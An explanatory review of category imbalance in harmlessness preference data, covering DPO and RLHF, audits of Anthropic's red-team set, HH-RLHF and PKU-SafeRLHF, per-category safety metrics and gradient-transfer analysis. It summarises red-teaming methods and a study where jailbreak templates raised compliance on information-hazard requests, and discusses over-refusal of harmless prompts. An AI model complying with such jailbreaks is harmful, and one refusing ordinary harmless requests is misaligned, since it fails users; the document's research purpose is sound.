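# Category imbalance in harmlessness preference data and its effect on uneven safety

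## What harmlessness preference data is and how safety is measured by category

A language model that has only been pretrained will continue almost any text, including a request for instructions on building a bomb. Developers train it further to decline such requests, and much of that training uses preference pairs. Each pair consists of a prompt and two answers, with the less harmful answer marked. A collection of these pairs is a harmlessness preference dataset. Many of the prompts come from red teaming, in which people or other models try to make a model produce harmful output so that its developers can find and fix the failures.

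These datasets do not cover all harms evenly. Hate speech and ordinary crime appear much more often than child abuse or cruelty to animals. Category imbalance means large differences like these in how much of the training prompts each type of harm makes up. The practical question is whether a model trained on such data ends up less safe on the harms that the data rarely contain. This is hard to establish, partly because the shares depend on who sorted the prompts and partly because the usual safety scores average over categories.

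### From a conversation to a trained model

*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes how the AI company Anthropic built one of the earliest large collections of harmlessness preference data. The researchers recruited 324 crowdworkers in the United States and asked them to make an AI assistant behave badly in a chat window. They kept the instructions loose. They gave a few example topics, asked workers to keep to one topic per attack, and encouraged them to choose topics they could tolerate. After each turn the assistant produced two answers and the worker picked the more harmful one. This doubled the chance of catching a bad answer, and each choice also produced a preference pair. Ganguli and colleagues did not define "harmful" because they thought the concept was too subjective, so they relied on the workers' own judgement.

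Other teams change nearly every step of this recipe. For the *PKU-SafeRLHF* dataset (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2024), language models wrote more than three quarters of the prompts, following written guidelines for one harm category at a time. People and an AI annotator then jointly judged the answers for helpfulness and, separately, for harmlessness. In some safety datasets, the two answers in a pair differ more starkly. *Addition by Subtraction* (2026) describes pairs in which the chosen answer is a refusal and the rejected answer contains the prohibited content.

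Developers can use the pairs in two ways. The older is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), whose standard form is Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues' subject in a section of *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023). Developers first fit a reward model, a network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a score. They assume that the probability that a person prefers one answer to another depends only on the difference between the answers' scores, an assumption known as the Bradley–Terry model. They fit the network so that its scores make the recorded choices as probable as possible. They then use reinforcement learning to train the language model to produce high-scoring answers, with a penalty for drifting too far from the original model.

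Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in the same paper, does without the separate reward model. They showed that the language model which best solves the RLHF problem already determines the reward, up to a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels when one compares two answers to the same prompt. So the preference probability can be written with nothing but the language model's own probabilities, and training minimises this loss:

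$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}|}\sum_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)\in\mathcal{D}} \log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,h(x, y_w) - h(x, y_l)\,]\big), \qquad h(x,y) = \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$$

The prompt is *x*, the chosen ("winning") answer is *y_w* and the rejected ("losing") answer is *y_l*. The dataset 𝒟 contains |𝒟| pairs, and the loss is an average over them. π_θ(*y* | *x*) is the probability that the model in training, with adjustable weights θ, assigns to answer *y* after prompt *x*. π_ref is the same probability under a reference model, normally a frozen copy from before this stage. The difference *h* between the two logarithms measures how much more or less likely training has made an answer. The positive number β sets how strongly the loss keeps the model close to the reference, and the logistic function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and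 1.

At the start of training the two models agree, so *h* is zero for both answers and each pair contributes a loss of about 0.69. With β = 0.1, if training raises the log-probability of the chosen answer by 10 and lowers that of the rejected answer by 10, the loss for that pair drops to about 0.13. The formula has no term for harm category, so category affects the loss only through how many pairs of each kind 𝒟 contains. Liu, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*, attribute the method's spread to its lower computing requirements and greater stability, which are also why small academic groups can run experiments with it.

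### Who assigns the categories

A harm category is a named type of harm, such as fraud or self-harm, taken from a stated list. In many datasets, categories are added only after the prompts are collected. Ganguli and colleagues had reviewers tag a sample of 1,000 conversations, about 3% of the collection, with up to two of 20 topics each. "Other" was a common tag, and Ganguli and colleagues concluded that a fixed list is unlikely ever to be complete. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026) used a language model, GPT-4o-mini, to place every training and test prompt in one of eleven harm categories or a leftover category.

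The resulting shares depend heavily on how finely the taxonomy divides harms. Kumar and colleagues call a category under-represented when it holds less than 5% of the training prompts, and "rare category" usually means one below that threshold. The taxonomy in *Opir* (2026) has 16 categories at its top level, 126 at the next and 854 at the bottom. If a dataset's prompts were spread evenly over this taxonomy, each top-level category would hold 6.25% of them and each second-level category about 0.8%, so every second-level category would be rare even though no top-level category was.

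Merging categories can also hide a shortage of data in one of them. *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPUDeployable Safety Classification* (2026) merges the 12 hazards of MLCommons AILuminate, a public standard, into seven categories for a safety classifier. Self-harm stayed separate because it did not combine cleanly with any other hazard, which left it with little training data. Merging it into a broader class of physical harms would have hidden the shortage without adding any examples.

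Xie, Qi and colleagues (2024), in *SORRY-Bench*, argue for fine-grained categories. A label like "Illegal Activities" covers very different things, and what counts as illegal varies by country and decade. They took the categories of ten earlier test datasets and split up the vague ones to get 44, using GPT-4 to map the old prompts onto the new categories. But Ji and colleagues, working with 19 categories, found that finer categories overlap more. Their labels for economic crime and white-collar crime, for example, correlate at 0.55. When two categories overlap that much, the share of the data in either one understates how much related material the model saw in training.

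Comparing datasets also requires judgement. *SalamahBench* (2026) treats the MLCommons hazard list as the nearest thing to a common reference, but notes that many organisations keep their own definitions. *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets* (2026) counts at least ten labelling schemes that do not correspond to one another, and calls translation between them "a documented judgment, not a measurement". For that reason, *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (2026) avoids direct translation and relabels an entire corpus drawn from nine datasets. Several language models vote on the labels, and human experts settle disputes. A figure such as "2% of prompts concern malware" is therefore best read alongside the name of the taxonomy and who or what applied it.

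### Other things that go by the name of imbalance

Category imbalance is an uneven split of harmlessness data among types of harm. Papers on safety training also use "imbalance" for a separate issue, the ratio of helpful to harmless data. Changing this ratio would probably make a model more or less cautious on every topic at once. Ganguli and colleagues observed that a model can be harmless simply by refusing to help, so they also trained their preference models on comparisons of helpfulness. *DT-Guard* (2026), which builds training data for a guardrail (a classifier that screens prompts and answers), treats a similar pair of problems in separate steps. One step sets the ratio of safe, unsafe and borderline examples at roughly 5.5:4:0.5, and another samples from nine risk types so that the common ones do not crowd out the scarce ones.

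A more recent use of "balance" concerns the two answers within a single preference pair. In *Improving Safety Alignment via Balanced Direct Preference Optimization*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked whether a model understands the chosen and rejected answers equally well. They measured this with mutual information, which is how much knowing the prompt reduces the model's uncertainty about the words of the answer. In 20,000 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF, two open models of about 7 billion parameters often scored higher on this measure for one answer than for the other. When Zhao and colleagues split the pairs at the median gap and ran DPO on each half, the half with smaller gaps produced the safer model. On Mistral-7B, the difference was 1.28 points on one safety benchmark and 4 on another. "Balanced" in the paper's title refers to this gap rather than to harm categories, so a dataset with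 equal shares of fraud, self-harm and malware could still be unbalanced in this sense.

### Measuring safety one category at a time

The basic measure of safety is the harmful response rate, the share of harmful requests that the model answers harmfully. Companies tend to report the complement. For example, Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 gives a "harmless response rate" over 16 policy areas and seven languages. A model that refused everything would score perfectly, so evaluations also need to measure over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests. Researchers often do this with XSTest, a set of harmless prompts that resemble dangerous ones.

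Measuring uneven safety requires the harmful response rate for each category. The worst-category gap is the difference in this rate between a model's weakest and strongest categories. Suppose one category supplies 90% of a test's prompts and the model answers 2% of them harmfully, while a second category supplies the other 10% and the model answers 40% of those harmfully. The pooled rate is 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 40% = 5.8%, which looks low, but the mean over categories is 21%, the worst category's rate is 40%, and the worst-category gap is 38 points. If a new training run cuts the large category's rate to 1% but raises the small category's rate to 45%, the pooled rate still improves to 5.4%.

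Through the API and without a system prompt, Fable 5.1's harmless response rate was 94.67%, against 96.34% for the earlier Claude Opus 5, and Anthropic traced most of that difference to one policy area, illegal substances. *Who Judges the Judges?* (2026), a Chinese-language safety benchmark, found that model rankings change from one category to the next. It also found that results depend on how failure is defined. Under adversarial questioning, illegal activities had the lowest mean unsafe rate of its seven top-level categories, at 18.27%, but the highest rate of answers that someone could readily act on.

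The most obvious problem with per-category rates is small samples. Xie and colleagues wrote ten prompts for each of their 44 categories. Equal counts make the pooled rate the same as the mean over categories, but with only ten prompts, one answer moves a category's rate by ten percentage points. If a model had a true rate of 20% in every category, chance alone would put at least one category at 50% or higher about three times in four, and would almost certainly put another at zero, so a large worst-category gap on such a test is weak evidence that the true rates differ.

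Categories may also differ in how hard their test questions are. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports safe completion rates on conversations chosen because existing models handled them badly, and states that the error rates do not represent ordinary traffic. Anthropic grades its multi-turn conversations against a separate rubric for each risk area and advises against comparing those scores across categories.

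Part of any gap between categories can also come from the choice of judge, which is usually another model. *RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026) ran three automated safety judges over the same answers. Overall they flagged similar proportions, between 14% and 20%, but one flagged far fewer answers on cyberattacks and financial crime than the others did, and more on chemical weapons and explosives. Comparing a judge's decisions with human labels helps reveal its errors. Kumar and colleagues found that their judge agreed with people on 93% of 200 responses, and that 13 of its 14 errors were harmful answers it passed as safe.

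### The causal question and its rivals

The question is how much, if at all, safety on a harm category would change if only that category's share of the data changed, with the same starting model and training procedure. Comparing categories' shares with their harmful response rates cannot show this, because rare categories tend to differ from common ones in other ways. The experiments that come closest mostly use open models of about 3 to 9 billion parameters, so their results may not apply to frontier systems.

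Some categories may be harder to handle safely than others. In the illegal-substances failures that Anthropic describes, the model declined to name an injection dose but then gave details on how to inject more safely. Many of these answers discouraged drug use, and the grading was deliberately strict. A topic where harm reduction and assistance use the same facts would probably produce failures whatever its share of the training data.

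Poor label quality is a serious alternative to category imbalance as an explanation for uneven safety. A "chosen" answer is often only the less bad of two. Kumar and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini check the pairs in two widely used datasets and found that 82.2% of the chosen answers in PKU-SafeRLHF were unsafe. In the single-turn part of Anthropic's HH-RLHF data, 87.2% of the rejected answers were safe, since many annotators had marked them down for being unhelpful. In one such pair, the rejected answer politely refuses to give out a senator's home address. Only 11.8% of the pairs had a safe chosen answer and an unsafe rejected one. *BSO* (2026) describes a partial fix, SafeDPO, which uses separate safety labels to flip any pair whose preferred answer is unsafe and whose other answer is safe. If faulty pairs cluster in certain categories, a category can make up a large share of the data but provide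 very little usable training signal.

A model's behaviour also depends on tendencies it had before safety training. Kumar and colleagues started from "abliterated" models, whose built-in refusals had been removed, so that any later safety behaviour would have to come from their own data. The ordinary releases of the same models already had very low harmful response rates. Earlier tendencies can also work against safety. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026) reports on a 1-billion-parameter Brazilian-Portuguese model with a strong tendency to comply. After one DPO run with near-perfect training metrics, the model refused none of 16 held-out harmful requests. The test was tiny, but it shows that including preference pairs in the dataset doesn't guarantee the behaviour they are meant to teach.

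Finally, people disagree about what a model should refuse. Xie and colleagues point out that hate speech can be a crime in Germany but is often protected in the United States. Developers may also reasonably choose to allow some of the paper's 44 categories, such as legal advice. Of the more than 50 models tested, only Gemini-1.5-flash consistently refused to give legal advice. A high "harmful" rate in that category may reflect the developer's decision, and adding more legal-advice prompts to the training data would not lower it unless the developer wanted those prompts refused.

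## Audits of what red-team and preference datasets contain

Researchers need to know which harms are rare in the data before they can ask whether those harms end up less well covered. Outsiders mostly cannot find this out for the most widely used models because, as Harandizadeh, Salinas and Morstatter (2024) point out in *Risk and Response in Large Language Models*, much of the preference data behind commercial models is proprietary. Auditors have therefore studied a few public collections, mainly those that Anthropic released in 2022. These collections are old and may differ considerably from the training data of current frontier models, but they still matter because other developers built on them. Meta, for example, used Anthropic's red-team data in the safety training of Llama 2-Chat.

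### Collecting Anthropic's red-team set

Ganguli and colleagues recruited 324 crowdworkers, who made 38,961 attacks on Anthropic's models between November 2021 and June 2022. An attack is a whole conversation, usually one to four turns long, in which the worker tries to get the assistant to produce something harmful.

Among the 1,000 sampled conversations that reviewers later tagged, the five most common topics were discrimination and injustice, hate speech and offensive language, violence and incitement, non-violent unethical behaviour such as lying or cheating, and bullying and harassment. Child abuse, self-harm, sexual exploitation and human trafficking, terrorism and organised crime, and animal abuse were among the less common tags. A map of the whole collection, in a memo by Ganguli and colleagues, gives a similar impression. The researchers placed similar conversations close together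 and labelled the visible clusters by hand. Eight of the 26 labels concern insults, profanity or discriminatory remarks, and none refers to self-harm, child abuse or terrorism. The labels don't show how large each cluster is, so they are weaker evidence than the tags.

This procedure could easily produce a skewed collection. Someone asked for "harmful" output without a definition will probably start with whatever comes to mind first, which for many people is an insult or a crime. The researchers, worried about harming workers, also encouraged them to stay within their own risk tolerance. That instruction was humane, but it probably led to fewer examples about subjects like child abuse and suicide, which many people would rather not write about.

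Pay also contributed to this. All but 17 of the workers came from Amazon's Mechanical Turk platform, where they earned between $7.50 and $9.50 for each set of five conversations, regardless of how long the conversations took. Some of them saved time by using templates. One template was a request for an insulting term for a given group, starting with a given letter, so a worker could produce many attacks by changing only the group and the letter. These attacks form their own cluster on the map.

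The work was also concentrated among a few people. About 50 workers wrote about 80% of the attacks, averaging roughly 620 each, while everyone else averaged fewer than 30. At that rate, one prolific worker who stuck to a single subject could add 1.6 percentage points to a category's share. Ganguli and colleagues found 916 attacks that sought personal information such as home addresses, which is 2.4% of the collection and fewer than two prolific workers wrote on average. They checked that prolific workers had not distorted their results about which models were easier to attack, but that check doesn't cover the mix of topics.

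The workers' backgrounds may matter too. Of the 115 who answered a demographic survey, 94 identified as white, ten as Black, three as Asian and one as Hispanic, and none was under 25. Because the survey was anonymous, the researchers could not examine whether workers' backgrounds affected the kinds of attack they chose.

Some harms are missing altogether. Anthropic had trained the models partly on Python code, yet Ganguli and colleagues saw no attacks that used this ability, such as a request for a program to overload a website. They thought experts might have supplied such attacks. They could also have mentioned code in the instructions, but preferred not to steer the workers. Expertise also matters for labels. A crowdworker who asks for bomb-making instructions may not know whether the answer would work, and so may not be able to say which of two answers is more harmful.

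Ganguli and colleagues suggested combining their open-ended approach with one in which developers start from a list of harms and ask for attacks targeting each. PKU-SafeRLHF is closer to the list-based approach, since most of its prompts were written specifically for one of 19 categories. Its labels also record three levels of severity. A list helps developers avoid overlooking the harms on it, but they can still miss harms it omits, and equal numbers of prompts can still yield unequal numbers of useful pairs.

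The tag ranking is also an imperfect guide to what Anthropic trained on. Half of the tagged conversations were sampled from 3,081 attacks on a 52-billion-parameter model trained with RLHF. The other half were sampled from 17,739 attacks on a model of the same size that had only a prompt telling it to be helpful, honest and harmless. Anthropic used only comparisons from this second set of attacks to train the harmlessness preference model, which scored answers during later training, so half of the tagged conversations played no part in training it.

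### Sorting every attack

Harandizadeh and colleagues tried to categorise the whole collection. They found human tags on only 742 conversations in the public release, about 2%, so they used BERTopic, a program that groups texts by similarity of meaning, which found 38 topics. They then matched the topics by hand to the existing tags, and the tags to the five broad risks in Do-Not-Answer, a set of 939 test prompts that a responsible model should decline. For example, they matched a topic whose typical words were "drugs", "drug" and "cocaine" to the tag "making and smuggling drugs", which they placed under malicious uses. Another of the five risks, information hazards, covers requests for private or safety-critical information.

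The table gives their counts and the shares calculated from them. The last column covers only attacks on the prompted models. About four fifths of those attacks were on the 52-billion-parameter model that supplied the training comparisons.

| Risk | Attacks | Share of all attacks | Attacks rated successful | Share of attacks on prompted models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious uses | 12,397 | 31.8% | 3,498 | 30.6% |
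| Discrimination and hateful content | 9,907 | 25.4% | 2,128 | 25.0% |
| Information hazards | 1,713 | 4.4% | 309 | 6.2% |
| Misinformation and chatbot-interaction harms | 3,579 | 9.2% | 442 | 8.7% |
| Not assigned to any topic | 11,365 | 29.2% | 2,557 | 29.6% |

Malicious uses outnumber information hazards by about seven to one. Information hazards make up 4.4% of all attacks but 6.2% of those that BERTopic could assign to a topic, so whether they fall below the 5% threshold for a rare category depends on the denominator. Their share varies even more with the model under attack. They account for 6.2% of attacks on the prompted models but only about 1% of attacks on the models that generated 16 answers and kept the least harmful. Ganguli and colleagues assigned workers to models at random, which should have evened out the topics. The gap may come from changes over the eight months of collection,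 or from the habits of a few prolific workers. In either case, the average for a released dataset can differ noticeably from the mix in the part that a developer used for training.

The unassigned conversations are a bigger problem. If a fifth of them concerned private or safety-critical information, the share of information hazards would more than double, to about 10%. Harandizadeh and colleagues checked their sorting against the human tags. They found substantial agreement for the three largest named risks other than misinformation and chatbot-interaction harms. Agreement was poor for those two, and the researchers excluded both from the rest of the study. The count of 3,579 is therefore much less reliable than the counts above it.

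Harandizadeh and colleagues attribute the shortage of information hazards to letting workers use their own intuition about harm. This fits what is known about how the data was collected, but they had no dataset collected with a written definition of harm to compare it with. Some of the difference in category sizes must also come from the taxonomy. The largest category, "Malicious uses", is very broad, and splitting it into drugs, theft and so on would shrink it without changing any of the conversations.

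### Inside the Helpful and Harmless dataset

Anthropic's best-known preference dataset, Helpful and Harmless (HH-RLHF), came out of the same research programme. Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024) describe their study of it, *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, as the first external audit of a preference dataset. They counted more than 1,000 citations of the dataset and more than 200 models trained on it.

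The dataset has two parts. In the helpful part, about 73% of the data, workers asked for advice or assistance and chose the more helpful answer. In the harmless part, they tried to provoke harmful answers and marked the more harmful one. They were given no definition of "helpful" or "harmful". Chehbouni and colleagues ran a topic model on each part and found only one shared topic, talk about the conversation itself. The helpful part dealt with cooking, history and holidays, and the harmless part with topics such as digital piracy, relationships and alcohol.

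Chehbouni and colleagues grouped the red-team prompts into ten clusters to see what workers took "harmful" to mean. They used *k*-means, an algorithm that sorts items into a fixed number of clusters by similarity. There is one cluster each for racist language, other offensive language, drugs, theft, other crimes, violence, privacy, sexual content, and harmful pranks. The tenth contains prompts that the researchers called irrelevant.

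Harmful pranks formed their own cluster, while self-harm, child abuse, terrorism and malware did not. Prompts on those topics may still be present, because *k*-means assigns every prompt to a cluster, and a handful about self-harm would join the nearest large one. Although the method is good at finding big categories, it measures small ones poorly, which is a problem when those are the categories of interest.

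The "irrelevant" cluster contains prompts that would not lead a model to say anything harmful, such as a question about whether time flows only forward. Elsewhere in the data, one worker asked what the assistant would write with alphabet soup, while others asked about bestiality and violent crime. The dataset has no severity labels, so each of these prompts counts the same in training. Chehbouni and colleagues also object to treating such different problems as a single notion of harmlessness. They argue that preventing leaks of private data may take different methods and expertise from reducing social bias.

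The audit also compared how often 50 words that describe people's identity appeared in the helpful and harmless parts of the dataset. "Old", "young" and "American" were over-represented in the helpful part, whereas "Muslim" and "Jewish" appeared more often in the harmless part. A model trained on both parts could learn to treat the word "Muslim" as a sign of a harmful request. This would lead to over-refusal rather than harmful answers, and it could happen even if every harm category had the same number of prompts.

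The most striking part of the audit concerns the answers. Chehbouni and colleagues first read 400 conversations to work out a set of labels. They then drew a random 10% of the roughly 42,000 chosen answers in the harmless part and labelled all 4,200 by hand. They did not ask whether the chosen answer was better than the rejected one, only what it was like in itself:

- 11.8% were acceptable. The assistant declined for safety reasons, or explained why the request was harmful.
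- 44.5% were unhelpful. They did no harm because the model had failed in some way, for example by producing nonsense, repeating the question or misunderstanding it.
- 43.7% were harmful. They answered the request or voiced harmful opinions about minorities, and won only because the alternative was worse.

With a sample this large, chance would shift these percentages by only a point or two. Labelling is a more likely source of error, since each conversation got a single label from one of the paper's authors. Other readers would surely have labelled some conversations differently, but they would have to disagree on a very large number of them to turn 12% into a majority.

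This changes how to interpret a category's size when studying imbalance. Suppose a dataset has 5,000 prompts about theft and the 11.8% rate applies to them. About 590 would give the model an example of a sensible way to handle a request about theft, while for some 2,200 the preferred answer would be harmful. Training on such a pair can still teach a model to prefer the less harmful of two bad answers, but this is different from teaching it to decline.

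Chehbouni and colleagues surveyed 100 of the most relevant papers that cite the work behind the dataset, and fewer than half were about safety. Others used the data as a benchmark for preference training in general, or cited the work as background. This may help explain why the data went so long without an outside check of its contents.

### Why prompt counts mislead

Kumar and colleagues checked the labels in PKU-SafeRLHF and HH-RLHF because they needed clean pairs for DPO. They used GPT-4o-mini to judge the answers against a policy covering dangerous content, hate speech, sexually explicit material and harassment. They kept a pair only if its chosen answer was safe and its rejected answer was unsafe.

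| | PKU-SafeRLHF | HH-RLHF, single-turn part |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs before filtering | 43,452 | 49,388 |
| Chosen answer unsafe | 82.2% | 6.6% |
| Rejected answer safe | 2.1% | 87.2% |
| Pairs kept | 6,962 (16.0%) | 3,969 (8.0%) |

Of 92,840 pairs, 10,931 were kept. PKU-SafeRLHF has too few safe chosen answers, while HH-RLHF has nearly the opposite problem, with too few unsafe rejected answers. One prompt in PKU-SafeRLHF is about how to hide a licence plate to get free petrol. The chosen answer discusses where to put the plate, and the rejected answer is only a question about whether anything would help.

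Chehbouni and colleagues judged 43.7% of chosen answers in HH-RLHF harmful, while Kumar and colleagues put the figure at 6.6%, probably because the two teams looked at different material. Chehbouni and colleagues sampled only the harmless part. Kumar and colleagues used the single-turn conversations and do not say they came only from the harmless part. If the single-turn conversations have the same mix as the whole dataset, about 27% belong to the harmless part, and one would expect around 12% of chosen answers to be harmful. The judge could account for some of the remaining gap, since when it errs, it tends to label harmful answers safe. The difference in material would also help explain the 87.2%, since in a comparison about recipes, for example, both answers are safe and the worse one is just less useful.

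It follows that the 8% survival rate should not be read as a verdict on the red-team pairs alone. (The survival rate for both datasets together is 11.8%, which happens to equal the share of acceptable answers in the other audit. The two numbers measure different things.)

Heavy filtering can change a dataset's balance as well as its size. PKU-SafeRLHF supplied 47% of the pairs before filtering and 64% afterwards. The two sources probably cover different harms, since their makers collected them so differently, so the mix of harms probably changed too. After filtering, two broad categories (illegal activity; and hate, harassment and violence) held just over half of the prompts, while seven rare categories together held 14%. The smallest category, with 0.9% of the filtered set, would have only about 100 pairs.

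A filter could also remove a larger share of the pairs for one harm than for another. Suppose two categories have 1,000 prompts each, and 16% of the pairs survive in one and 8% in the other, the same rates as for the two datasets above. The categories would look balanced in an audit that counted prompts, but a developer who trained on the surviving pairs would be using 160 examples of one harm and 80 of the other.

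Anthropic's red-team set shows how such an imbalance could arise. When an attack fails, both of the assistant's answers may well be harmless, in which case the pair provides little information about harm. Failure rates also vary by topic. Ganguli and colleagues found that requests for advice on violence seemed to succeed more often than attempts to draw out offensive language. They also report in their memo that workers rated attacks involving misinformation as more successful than those involving digital piracy. In the counts by Harandizadeh and colleagues, information hazards are outnumbered by malicious uses 7.2 to one among all attacks, and 11.3 to one among successful attacks.

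Attack success is an unreliable measure, however. Workers rated their own attacks, and when Ganguli and colleagues had three reviewers rate a sample again, agreement among the four raters was only 0.32, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Reducing the ratings to yes or no raised agreement to 0.49. People who disagree about whether an attack worked will probably also disagree about which of two answers is worse, at least in close cases.

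Repetition inflates counts too. A hundred attacks from the insult template add a hundred prompts to the hate-speech total but fewer than a hundred different situations. Some repetition remains even in cleaned data. Kumar and colleagues had to drop about 280 of their 10,931 pairs for one model to keep the same prompt from appearing in both training and test data. That check finds only identical prompts that fell on both sides of the split, so it does not detect near-copies. If near-copies are concentrated in the large categories, as the templates suggest, those categories are less well covered than they look, and the real imbalance is smaller than the counts imply. Faulty pairs and repeated prompts can therefore bias the estimate of imbalance in different directions, and no audit described here corrects for both.

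### Test sets have a different mix

Some of the most detailed work on categories concerns test data. For instance, the ten datasets that Xie and colleagues mapped onto the categories of SORRY-Bench were all for testing models. Their make-up reflects what researchers thought worth testing, so it is poor evidence of what any model was trained on, even if some of the same thinking shaped the training data.

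Test sets can differ a great deal from red-team and training data in their mix of harm categories. Do-Not-Answer has 248 prompts on information hazards and 243 on malicious uses, whereas the ratio in Anthropic's red-team set is about one to seven. Kumar and colleagues compared their cleaned training data with three test sets, AdvBench, SORRY-Bench and HEx-PHI. The categories with under 5% of the training prompts supplied 39% of the test prompts.

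Kumar and colleagues also tested whether the prompts differ in other ways. They turned each prompt into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then trained a simple classifier to tell training prompts from test prompts. They measured its performance by AUC, the probability that it ranks a random test prompt as more test-like than a random training prompt. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect separation. The classifier scored between 0.964 and 0.998 on the three test sets. When they split the training data in half and used the classifier to tell the halves apart, it scored 0.503.

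Different harms alone can hardly explain such a clean separation, because more than 60% of the test prompts belong to categories that are also common in training. Wording probably explains much of it. A typical AdvBench prompt is a blunt command to develop a script that spreads malware, whereas the prompt about the licence plate reads like something a person might type into a chat window. This complicates any comparison between a category's share of the training data and its test results. A model may fail on malware prompts because its training data contained few examples involving malware or few prompts phrased as blunt commands.

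### From contents to effects

None of these audits can establish that category imbalance makes a model less safe, because they measure only what the data contain. Fifty prompts about self-harm might be enough for a model that already tends to respond carefully, but far too few for one that doesn't.

Harandizadeh and colleagues show how tempting it can be to infer a dataset's effects from its contents. After counting the attacks, they sent 667 of the Do-Not-Answer prompts to five chat models from 2023, including GPT-4 and the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2-Chat. The models mostly refused or rebutted requests involving malicious uses or hateful content, but they mostly responded to information-hazard prompts by saying they didn't know. GPT-4 did so for 77% of those prompts and declined outright for about 21%. The researchers then wrapped the prompts in two jailbreak templates, standard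 wordings meant to get around a model's safety training, and tried them on three models. All three complied more often with information-hazard requests than with the other two kinds.

The category with the fewest prompts in Anthropic's data was also the one in which the models were easiest to jailbreak. Imbalance could explain this, but other explanations fit just as well. The models came from different developers, who had used different and mostly undisclosed data, and one of them, Vicuna, had no preference training at all. A model's reply that it doesn't know someone's address may be accurate, and an address it gives under a jailbreak may be made up. Harandizadeh and colleagues also acknowledge that companies may have become better at blocking known jailbreaks for some risks than for others.

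Separating these explanations requires changing the data, retraining and comparing the results. Chehbouni and colleagues removed every prompt that contained an identity term and trained three models of under 3 billion parameters on the remaining data. Two of the three refused fewer harmless requests than versions trained on the full dataset.

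## What the training objective predicts for rare categories

If 5% of a dataset's pairs concern self-harm, a model may learn about self-harm at more or less than 5% of the speed it would on self-harm data alone, because training on pairs about fraud or hate speech can also help or hurt. This effect can be calculated from the loss function, but the calculation requires a quantity that can't be determined by counting prompts. The worked numbers are illustrations under stated assumptions, not estimates for any real model.

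### One training step

The DPO loss is an average over pairs, so grouping the pairs by harm category leaves its value unchanged:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \sum_k p_k\,\mathcal{L}_k(\theta)$$

Here *p_k* is category *k*'s share of the pairs and ℒ_k is the average loss over that category's pairs. A reward model's loss splits the same way. Engineers who train one model on several tasks usually choose the weights in such a sum deliberately, but in a pooled preference dataset the weights are whatever shares data collection happened to produce.

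Suppose there are only two groups, rare pairs (*r*) and common pairs (*c*), with shares that add up to 1. Each group has a gradient, *g_r* or *g_c*, which points in the direction that raises its loss fastest. A training step with learning rate η moves the model's weights by −η(*p_r g_r* + *p_c g_c*). If the step is small, the loss on the rare category falls by approximately

$$\eta\, g_r\cdot(p_r g_r + p_c g_c) \;=\; \eta\,\lVert g_r\rVert^2\,(p_r + p_c\,t), \qquad t = \frac{g_r\cdot g_c}{\lVert g_r\rVert^2}$$

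A step on rare pairs alone would reduce that loss by η‖*g_r*‖². The bracket *p_r* + *p_c t* is therefore the fraction of that reduction achieved by a step on the mixed dataset, or the rare category's effective share. The transfer coefficient *t* measures how much a common pair helps with the rare category, compared with a rare pair. At *t* = 1 the two are equally useful, at 0 the common pair has no effect, and below 0 it increases the rare category's loss. The coefficient can exceed 1 if the common gradient is long enough.

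In work on advertising, Yang, Zhao and colleagues (2023) use the same inner product to measure how much one prediction task helps another (*Gradient Coordination for Quantifying and Maximizing Knowledge Transference in Multi-Task Learning*). *Measuring and Harnessing Transference in Multi-Task Learning* (2020) suggests comparing that help with the effect of a task's update on its own loss, which is the comparison *t* expresses.

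| Transfer coefficient *t* | Effective share, 5% rare data | Effective share, 10% rare data |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| 0.9 | 0.905 | 0.91 |
| −0.05 | 0.0025 | 0.055 |

With no transfer, doubling the rare data at the expense of common data doubles progress. With *t* = 0.9, it changes almost nothing, because the common pairs already supplied most of the progress. In the last row, a slightly negative *t* cancels nearly all progress at 5%, since 19 common pairs push the wrong way for every rare pair. Doubling the rare data then multiplies progress by 22. If *t* fell below about −0.053, each step would make the 5% category worse. Only experiments that train on one harm and test on another can show which row is realistic.

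The coefficient also changes during training. In Yang and colleagues' advertising models, the angle between the two tasks' gradients narrowed at first and later widened. A scarce task also gained from an abundant one in one of their datasets, which had 3.4 million clicks but only 18,000 purchases. A model trained on both predicted purchases better than one trained on purchases alone, with an AUC of 0.667 against 0.659, while its click predictions got very slightly worse.

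### What makes two categories help each other

Im and Li (2024), in *On the Generalization of Preference Learning with DPO*, worked out where this transfer comes from in a simplified model with one-word answers, in which training changes only the last layer. They followed the margin of a pair, which is the quantity inside σ in the DPO loss:

$$m = \beta\,[\,h(x, y_w) - h(x, y_l)\,]$$

A positive margin means training has moved the model towards the chosen answer, relative to the reference model. In the simplified model, every training pair raises or lowers every other pair's margin. The size of this effect depends on how similarly the model represents the two prompts and on whether the pairs share answers.

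The answer part of that product is 2 when two pairs have the same chosen answer and the same rejected answer, and 0 when they have no answer in common. It is 1 if a pair about fraud and a pair about malware both prefer a refusal but reject different harmful answers, so refusals should carry over between harms to some extent. But if the best reply to a message about suicide is supportive and the rejected answer is a curt refusal, the fraud pair's chosen answer is the suicide pair's rejected answer. The answer part is then −1, and more fraud data could make the model worse at replying to people in distress.

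Im and Li tested their theory on statements that express personality traits and opinions, not on harm categories. In Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, the internal representations of statements from different traits shared a large component. Once the researchers subtracted it, the traits were almost independent of one another. They then trained Llama 2 on 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 traits for the same number of steps. The margins grew more slowly when there were more traits, on both training and new statements. One would expect this if transfer is weak and each trait's margin depends on that trait's own share of the data.

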